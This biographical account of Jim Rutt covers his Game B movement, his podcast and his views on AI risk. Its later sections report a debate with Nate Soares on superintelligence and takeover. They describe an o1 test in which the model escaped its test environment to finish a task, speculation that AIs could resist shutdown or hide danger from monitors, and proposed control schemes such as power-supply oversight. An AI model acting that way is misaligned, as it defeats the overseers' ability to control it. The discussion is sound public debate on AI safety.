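Commercial banks create most of the money in a modern economy. When a bank lends someone $10,000, it adds a new deposit to their account. The borrower can spend this money, which disappears as they repay the loan. New money therefore goes first to people banks consider worth lending to, and it comes with interest-bearing debt. Rutt told America2 that everyone at Staunton wanted to replace this system, and that his 2012 paper had contained a forerunner of his alternative, Dividend Money.

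A money dividend would give new money to citizens in equal shares, much as a company pays a dividend to its shareholders. If a country of 1 million people has $50 billion in circulation and needs 2% more, banks now create the extra $1 billion by lending more than borrowers repay. Under a dividend, the issuer would instead pay each citizen $1,000. To control the total, it would also have to stop banks from creating money through loans.

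One argument for such a change is that borrowers must keep earning more to pay interest, which pushes the economy to grow. Economists disagree about this, because banks spend much of the interest they receive, and borrowers can earn it back. A dividend would share out new money more equally. But companies would still compete and advertise to win it, so the dividend alone would not end the growth that worried Rutt. Someone would also still have to decide how much money to issue, and voters who received the payments might press for enough to cause inflation.

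### The free rider

Rutt thought every social order has to deal with a conflict between the good of the group and the good of the individual. His example was a battle between two bands of foragers. A band is most likely to win if all its fighters go to the front, but each fighter is safer hanging back. A fighter who hangs back still shares the benefits if the band wins, but if everyone hangs back, the band loses and they may all die.

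The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. A band has ten fighters, and victory is worth 100 points to each of them. Every fighter who goes to the front raises the chance of victory by 10 percentage points but takes a personal risk equivalent to losing 15 points.

| How many of the other nine fight | Your average payoff if you fight | Your average payoff if you hang back |
|---|---|---|
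| All nine | 85 | 90 |
| Five | 45 | 50 |
| None | −5 | 0 |

You always score 5 points more by making no effort, because your own effort earns you 10 points and loses you 15. But if all ten people reason this way, each gets 0 points instead of the 85 they would have had if everyone had made the effort.

A membrane could change this calculation by letting the community expel free riders. Suppose an expelled member loses 50 points. If the others catch one free rider in five, the average penalty for hanging back is 10 points, and fighting becomes the better choice. If they catch only one in 20, the average penalty is 2.5 points, and free riding is still the better choice. Small communities have an advantage because neighbours notice who does the work.

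Expulsion also has to hurt the person expelled. A forager without a band might die, but someone who leaves a Proto-B can rent a flat and find a job in Game A. Rutt wanted people to move easily between Proto-Bs, which would make expulsion even less of a punishment unless the communities shared records of bad behaviour. Sharing records would require some surveillance, which is one of the problems Game B is supposed to solve. Somebody must also be willing to confront the offender, and members may leave that to others too because it is unpleasant.

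Entry rules could help by keeping out the worst offenders. Rutt estimated that 1% or 2% of people are born without empathy, so a community of 150 random people would include two or three. But they may be hard to detect when they apply. Hall warned that modern life rewards people for appearing virtuous, and a community that selects people for using the right language may admit those who are best at imitating it.

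The rules could therefore work reasonably well inside a small settlement that its members would hate to leave, but they do much less between settlements. A Proto-B that pollutes a shared river, or takes more from a common insurance fund than it puts in, is also a free rider, and its own membrane gives the others no power over it. They could refuse to trade with it, but to do that they would need a shared way to judge disputes and enforce decisions. Agreeing on protocols does not remove this problem, which is the problem of government on a larger scale.

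### Essays, a film and an unfinished book

Besides writing essays, Rutt helped to produce the film *An Initiation to Game~B* with Jeff Gomez and Jake Ruiz, who also wrote, directed and animated it. In the film, three stewards help a woman realise that she must find her tribe and play a new game if humanity is to avoid destroying itself. The film prompted months of discussion, and Rutt talked about it with the philosopher Alexander Bard on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 065*).

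He also gave small private grants to people whose work he valued. In 2024 he gave one to Laurenson, then a single mother short of money, on the condition that she keep the source secret. She revealed it only after his death.

Rutt was working on a book about Game B "right up to the end", according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. A friend who commented on Rowson's obituary of Rutt had seen some of a planned series of essays earlier in 2026 and thought it made the whole idea clearer. The friend hoped Rutt's family would release the unfinished parts.

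Rutt and Hall described no working Proto-B to Denizen, and Rutt said younger members felt they needed to start such communities. There are therefore no results by which to judge the model. The closest thing to a trial was the founding group, which was smaller than a Proto-B and fell apart in under two years. But its members did not live together or depend on one another for a living, so its failure is better evidence of how the movement governed itself than of how a settlement would fare.

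### Criticism and replies

People who liked Rutt often complained that they couldn't tell what Game B was. Laurenson found the conversations so abstract that they drove her "up the wall", and she mostly stayed out of the online forums. The draft essay *Towards Game B*, which is sympathetic to Schmachtenberger's version, describes the new order as "yet to be invented". The movement's wiki calls Game B a "memetic tag" for many projects rather than an ideology.

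Rutt agreed with the description, but told Denizen it was good that Game B was still "large, amorphous and not sharply-defined", because its members were still exploring. Hall added that a neat definition lets people stop thinking too early. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme in its first years, but it became weaker with time. One of the wiki's definitions also counts any cooperative system that can outcompete exploitative ones as Game B. Game B cannot fail under that definition, because a community that failed would not count as Game B.

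A reader of Nate Hagens's newsletter wrote that almost all the hippie communes of the 1960s and 1970s had failed. Hall replied that many intentional communities collapse because they care more about looking good in a brochure than about their foundations. He wanted theory to guide new experiments so that they would at least "fail interestingly". Rutt also expected many failures, so he wanted several designs running at once. People would learn from this only if the communities recorded and compared their rules and results, including the failures. Even then, a design that suits enthusiastic volunteers might not suit everyone else.

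Scale is the hardest problem for Game B, because the founders wanted to reorganise a civilisation but could not keep together even 100 people who broadly agreed. Rutt called this ironic. He admitted that they had never discussed governance and had assumed it would emerge by itself, though they had since spent much of their time thinking about it. Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, suggested that dispersing may have been the right form of governance for such a large undertaking, and Rutt agreed. Separate experiments avoid the need for early agreement, but the communities would still have to agree on common rules once they began to trade and share resources.

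An interviewer for America2 asked Rutt what responsibility he bore for the results of putting such an idea into the world. "We own it," he replied. When the interviewer asked what would happen if it went in a direction he didn't want, Rutt said he had done the best he could.

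## The Jim Rutt Show and his views on AI (2019–2026)

Rutt spent much of his last seven years interviewing people on his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show. Its archive begins in July 2019, and by that autumn he was publishing about two episodes a week. In five weeks his guests included the biologist Stuart Kauffman, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, the military analyst John Robb and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Episode 343 came out on May 19, 2026. A second series, Currents, was numbered separately and reached at least episode 83, so he published more than 420 episodes in all.

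A typical episode was a long conversation about a guest's book, paper or project. Rutt prepared carefully. He told Nate Soares in *EP 327* that he had read Soares's book on AI, written notes and spent the morning deciding what he thought of its main proposal. Before recording about ten hours with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, he meditated for 40 days to learn a little about it. He swore freely and told guests when he disagreed. He liked to ask how a dishonest person would exploit their ideas, because he had seen users abusing online services by 1982.

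### The metacrisis

Many of his guests wrote about the metacrisis, the idea that ecological, technological, political and cultural crises share underlying causes and must be understood together. Game B rests on a similar diagnosis, and several of these writers, including Jordan Hall, Daniel Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry, had helped develop it. Rutt told Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Episode 160* (2023) that Landry had been on the show five or six times.

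Rutt told Greenberg about his idea of "deep peace", which shows how such crises can be linked. It starts from what he and his guests called a multipolar trap, in which rival companies keep advertising and rival countries keep arming because none can safely stop alone. Rutt argued that since about 1870, military power has depended on economic and technical strength, so a country that gives up growth risks being overpowered. Even a government that wanted to end economic growth for the sake of the environment would therefore be afraid to do it.

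Avoiding war would not end this trap, because countries would still prepare for it. Under deep peace, nobody would consider war possible. Rutt thought this might require countries to give up government secrets, let any citizen inspect any building or document, and be willing to punish cheats together. He admitted he did not know how to achieve this. Inspections would also be hard to start, because a government planning to cheat would have the most reason to refuse them.

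Vervaeke, one of Rutt's guests, believes that modern societies face a "meaning crisis", partly because many people have stopped believing in a world beyond the physical one. Rutt was unconvinced until the software executive Peter Wang explained it differently, saying that modern life fills people's time with choices that hardly matter, such as which of 200 shampoos to buy. Rutt thought he had missed the problem because he had always had important decisions to make.

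### Language models in 2023

The interview with Greenberg came out on June 1, 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Rutt explained that a large language model learns statistical relationships between words from a huge body of text, then uses them to predict which words come next. He thought this explained why the models invent facts. A model can describe George Washington's life well because its training text covers it many times, but that text contains much less about Rutt, so the model makes up plausible details.

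Rutt tested language models by asking them for the ten most prominent guests on his show. About half the people GPT-3.5 named had never been on it, though he might well have invited them. GPT-4 usually got nine or ten right. During the conversation, Greenberg asked the same question about his own podcast and got five real guests and five people who had not been on it, a couple of whom he had been planning to invite.

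Many models can now search the web, and reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, but both can still invent facts.

Rutt called language models the most important innovation since the personal computer. He expected them to flood the internet with spam, and people to defend themselves with AI "information agents" that would read websites for them and remove the advertisements. He first predicted that leading users would insist on this within 90 days, then revised his estimate to six months for the first examples and two years for wide use. He said Twitter earned only about $1 a month per active user, so a $1 subscription could replace its advertising. That would require every active user to pay; if only one in ten did, the subscription would have to be $10 a month.

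Rutt did not think language models would become generally intelligent by themselves. He compared them to the parts of the brain that handle language, and expected more from systems that combined language models with memory, logic and evolutionary methods.

Ben Goertzel, a friend who leads the open-source AI project OpenCog, had long argued for something similar. He was an early guest on The Jim Rutt Show, and in *Transcript of Episode 3* Rutt credits him with coining the term AGI, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Goertzel returned in *Currents 072* (2022), six weeks before ChatGPT's release, to explain why he thought deep neural networks were unsuited to human-level AGI. He discussed three alternatives, which would imitate intelligence at the level of thinking, of the brain or of chemistry. According to its description, *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI*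 covered OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, and Rutt's own early use of OpenCog.

In 2015 or 2016 the two friends had estimated that a symbolic AI, one that works with explicit concepts and rules, might reach human level on about 1,000 ordinary processor cores, a tiny amount of computing power by today's standards. But this was a rough calculation about a program nobody had built, so it reflects their hopes for the approach more than what AGI would need.

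### Six kinds of risk

Rutt gave Clearer Thinking a list of six risks from AI. He named the first after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years. In its worst case, an AI slightly cleverer than any person designs a better one, which does the same, and within six hours the latest version is a million times cleverer than anyone and takes over the world.

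| Risk | Example | Rutt's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway superintelligence | An AI repeatedly improves itself and kills everyone | Not zero, but it would not come directly from language models |
| People misusing narrow AI | Police states built on facial recognition, or more manipulative advertising | Already happening |
| Faster Game A | Companies use AI to produce and sell more, which does more damage to nature | Unstoppable, but AI also helps people building alternatives |
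| Loss of human ability | People hand over decisions until they can no longer make them | Slow but serious |
| Loss of habitat | Data centres and power plants gradually crowd out living things | The least worrying |
| Distance from reality | People deal with the world through AI agents and virtual places | Severe, and likely fairly soon |

When Greenberg brought up the concentration of power, Rutt added a seventh risk, that one company might dominate a whole field such as writing books and films.

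Rutt said the consensus was that AGI capable of running away was perhaps 20 years off, though some people thought language models could bring it within five. He wanted the US government to pay for much more independent research on the danger. But he dismissed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, comparing it to "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". He argued that the code was public and that a single rich cryptocurrency investor could pay to train a model.

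That year he also joined hundreds of AI researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The two positions are compatible because Rutt accepted that the danger was real but thought the pause would fail.

### The debate with Nate Soares

Rutt set out his views on superintelligence most fully in October 2025, when he interviewed Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Yudkowsky had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they mean the title literally. Soares's argument went roughly like this:

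1. Engineers write the program that trains an AI, but the training itself sets the trillions of numbers inside it. Nobody can read the AI's aims from those numbers or correct them by hand.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so an AI may acquire aims that merely happened to produce good behaviour in training. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it gave them a liking for tasty food, and they used their intelligence to invent Oreos.
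3. More capable AIs will pursue their aims more persistently, because persistence helps with difficult tasks.
4. A good future for people is a narrow target. A superintelligence aiming at something else would miss it, and would use the world's resources for its own purposes.

Rutt had been discussing these questions since 2009, when a MIRI researcher spoke at the Santa Fe Institute. A couple of months later, at the group's house in San Jose, he debated with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson how quickly an AI might improve itself. Rutt argued that it would be fast. He reasoned that people can hold only four to seven things in mind at once and struggle to add three-digit numbers, which leaves plenty of room for a greater intelligence. He also thought an AI could get people to do its work, because as a telephone hacker in the 1970s he had found it remarkably easy to talk people into doing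 things they were not supposed to do.

He still believed all this in 2025, and told Soares that he took the issue "with the utmost seriousness". But he questioned several steps of the argument.

The first was how little anyone understands about the inside of a neural network. Rutt had examined some small ones and thought the field was making progress. Soares replied that models were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. Nobody had explained in detail why Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, a much smaller model than today's, told a journalist that it loved him. Rutt suggested that MIRI define a "Soares threshold", the amount of understanding that would make it less worried. This was useful because without such a threshold it's hard to say what evidence would settle the disagreement.

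Rutt also doubted that language models want anything, since a model that tries to avoid being switched off might just be repeating what people have written about such situations. Soares answered with the example of a doctor's note that records a dose of epinephrine and then its effect. The doctor only has to write down what happens, but a model predicting the next words has to know what epinephrine does. Learning to predict human writing can therefore require more knowledge than the writers had.

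That is a good reply to the claim that models can only produce an average of what people say, but it does not show that they have aims. Soares's argument did not require them to have feelings, though, because he meant "wanting" in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue "wanted" to protect its queen. In that sense, an AI can resist being switched off even if it does so because it is imitating a character in a story.

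Rutt next objected that companies put language models inside ordinary software that determines what to ask them and what to do with the answers. He asked whether a model's own goals matter if people write the goals into that software. Soares thought this arrangement would last only while models were too weak to work alone. He said they could then manage tasks that take a person 30 minutes, but not 30 hours. Rutt agreed that there was "something to that", but pointed out that much corporate work is structured by nature. Models have since moved in the direction Soares expected and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves less of the work under the control of software that people can read.

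### Could AI solve the problem itself?

Soares told Rutt that critics in the 2000s had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, a far more limited AI from DeepMind, then did it. Rutt countered that if a limited AI could solve protein folding, perhaps another could work out how to make a superintelligence share human values before anyone built one.

Soares saw two differences between AlphaFold and an AI meant to solve alignment. AlphaFold learned from many proteins whose shapes scientists already knew, but nobody has a collection of solved alignment problems to train on. Scientists could also check AlphaFold's answers by experiment, whereas people might believe a wrong answer about alignment until it killed them. An AI clever enough to solve the problem might also realise that its preferences differed from people's and decide not to help.

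Rutt called this last point "a little bit of sleight of hand" because it assumed that the AI would have preferences of its own, which was the point in dispute. Soares offered some evidence from a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the server that the model was supposed to break into was not running. The model got out of its test environment and started the server with a command to output the data it was looking for. This shows that a model can find unexpected ways to complete a task, but o1 was still doing its assigned task, so the test is weaker evidence that a model would turn against its users. Soares's point that nobody could easily check the answer doesn't depend on the AI's motives, and Rutt did not respond to it.

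Rutt and Soares disagreed less about language models than it first seemed. Rutt said he "ain't too scared" of them, because they do not learn from experience once they are trained and have no long-term memory of their own. Soares also guessed that they would not reach superintelligence without some new idea. But Rutt had noticed that in August 2025 the best models began to reason about science as well as a middling doctoral student. He thought that this ability, combined with their ability to write code, might let them discover a better design for AI, and that this was the "keyhole" through which a runaway could begin. By then he saw language models as a possible indirect route to superintelligence, though still not a likely one.

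### A treaty or a switch

Soares and Yudkowsky want an international treaty to stop the race. Inspectors would monitor specialised AI chips and prevent larger training runs, and governments would ban much of the research on making AI smarter than people. Anyone with more computing power in one place than eight of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips would have to show what it was for. Rutt said many Americans would see this as tyranny. Soares compared it to the rules on enriching uranium, which hardly affect anyone's daily life.

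Rutt tentatively called the treaty "a mistake" because he thought two multipolar traps would defeat it. Companies could not stop for fear of losing money to competitors, nor could countries for fear of losing power to rivals. He also thought a failed campaign would draw attention away from nearer dangers, such as someone using AI to design a deadly virus. Soares replied that politicians who notice one danger of AI usually start to notice the others. He also thought that many governments did not yet know they were in a dangerous race, but had the power to stop it once they understood.

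Rutt proposed "a priesthood of the power supply" instead of the treaty. Its members would supervise every power plant able to generate at least a megawatt, and the power going into any site with more than eight H100s. If they saw something dangerous, they could cut power to data centres, and as a last resort black out a region or the whole world. Rutt thought countries were more likely to agree to this because they could keep developing AI in the meantime. He admitted it would be almost as hard to arrange as a ban. Soares thought it even less likely to work.

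Countries would give up less under the proposal, but it would need much of the same machinery as the treaty. Eight H100s and the server around them use only about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply, so the priests would have to know where the chips were. They would also have to recognise the danger in time, and a clever AI would have good reason to hide it. Shutting down a region's electricity would also cut off homes and hospitals, so people would be reluctant to do it on suspicion alone.

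Soares quoted AI company leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% to 25%. Rutt gave no figure of his own. At the end, he told Soares that they were on the same side "at the highest level" and that the book was valuable for raising the alarm, even if its argument turned out to be wrong.

### Aligning institutions as well as AI

Shortly before the Soares interview, Rutt spoke to Joe Edelman, an early member of Game B who now works at the Meaning Alignment Institute. Edelman argued that making an AI obey its user isn't enough, because markets and governments can still push it towards bad results. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, he says that clicks, purchases and votes record what people choose but not why. He wants AI systems to learn people's values, which he describes as the things they reliably pay attention to when making a certain kind of choice. For example, an AI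 agent renting out an event space might offer a discount to a group that teaches sustainable farming if the owner cares about that.

Rutt replied that the other side's agent would lie to get the discount and might create fake websites to support its story. Edelman agreed that such a system would need ways to check identities and reputations, but said many other people were working on those.

They also discussed breakfast cereal, where once one company adds sugar and wins over children, its competitors have to follow. Edelman thought such traps arise partly because markets respond to purchases but not to the regret that follows. But a company can know that its customers regret buying something and still profit from selling it. Another of his proposals deals with this better. An intermediary would bring together, say, 10,000 people who use an AI to learn, and pay the AI company more if they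 learned something. Rutt liked this, though he thought no society could change all its markets at once. He suggested trying such methods first in small communities with their own rules, as he had proposed for Game B.

### The California Institute for Machine Consciousness

In June 2025 Rutt became chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), founded by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. He joked to Soares that its aim was what every 14-year-old nerd had wanted, "to make a computer wake up". He also worried that doing it badly might speed up the disaster Soares feared. When Bach appeared on the show in 2026, for at least the fourth time, Rutt disclosed at the start that he was now CIMC's chairman emeritus.

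CIMC wants to test what it calls the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* summarises it as the claim that general-purpose computers with enough resources can be conscious, through "self-organized second-order perception" that makes the system more coherent. Second-order perception means noticing that one is perceiving, which a camera does not do when it registers a red light.

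Bach explained coherence by comparing the brain to a blockchain, in which many computers have to agree on who owns each coin. Different parts of the brain model different parts of the world. These models have to fit together, and he thinks consciousness may be the process that makes them do so.

Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious would prove little, since it has learned from people who write about their feelings. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* therefore proposes to build systems with the suspected mechanism and study how they work inside. Such experiments could show whether the mechanism develops in a computer and whether it makes the system more coherent, but they could not by themselves show that the system feels anything. CIMC's approach assumes that the right pattern of activity is all consciousness requires, and someone who rejects that assumption could accept every result and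 still deny that the system is conscious.

In *EP 334 Worldviews*, Rutt stressed that intelligence and consciousness are different. He said that a Waymo self-driving car handles traffic very well but is not conscious at all, while an animal might be conscious without being very clever. Bach questioned the Waymo example because the car does not learn new skills while it drives. If Rutt was right, a superintelligence could be dangerous without being conscious.

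### Worldviews

The conversation with Bach was part of Worldviews, a series in which Rutt asked guests how they saw the universe and their place in it. Other guests included the poker player Liv Boeree and Philip Rosedale, who created the virtual world Second Life. In one episode Rutt took the guest's role, and the researcher Brendan Graham Dempsey asked him 25 questions from a standard interview about meaning and belief.

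Rutt told Dempsey that two human inventions felt like turning points in the history of the universe: language, which let people pass knowledge from one generation to the next, and science, which gave them a way to test it. He said that with artificial general intelligence, "we may be creating a third one here."

He also thought humans might be the only general intelligence in the universe, by which he meant beings able to solve almost any problem given enough time and resources. He did not claim to know this, but he thought people should act as if it were true. If intelligent life is common, humanity's extinction would still leave others to explore the universe. If humans are alone, it might leave nobody. Rutt called protecting that future a "sacred obligation", though he believed in nothing supernatural. (If humans failed, his favourite candidate to replace them on Earth was the raccoon,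 given another 30 or 40 million years.)

He was more cautious about moral rules. He believed free speech was almost always good, but said he could not prove it and that there were exceptions. He had acted on this belief as a co-founder and president of the MIT Free Speech Alliance, a group that campaigns for free expression at his old university.

Rutt died on May 27, 2026, eight days after episode 343 came out.
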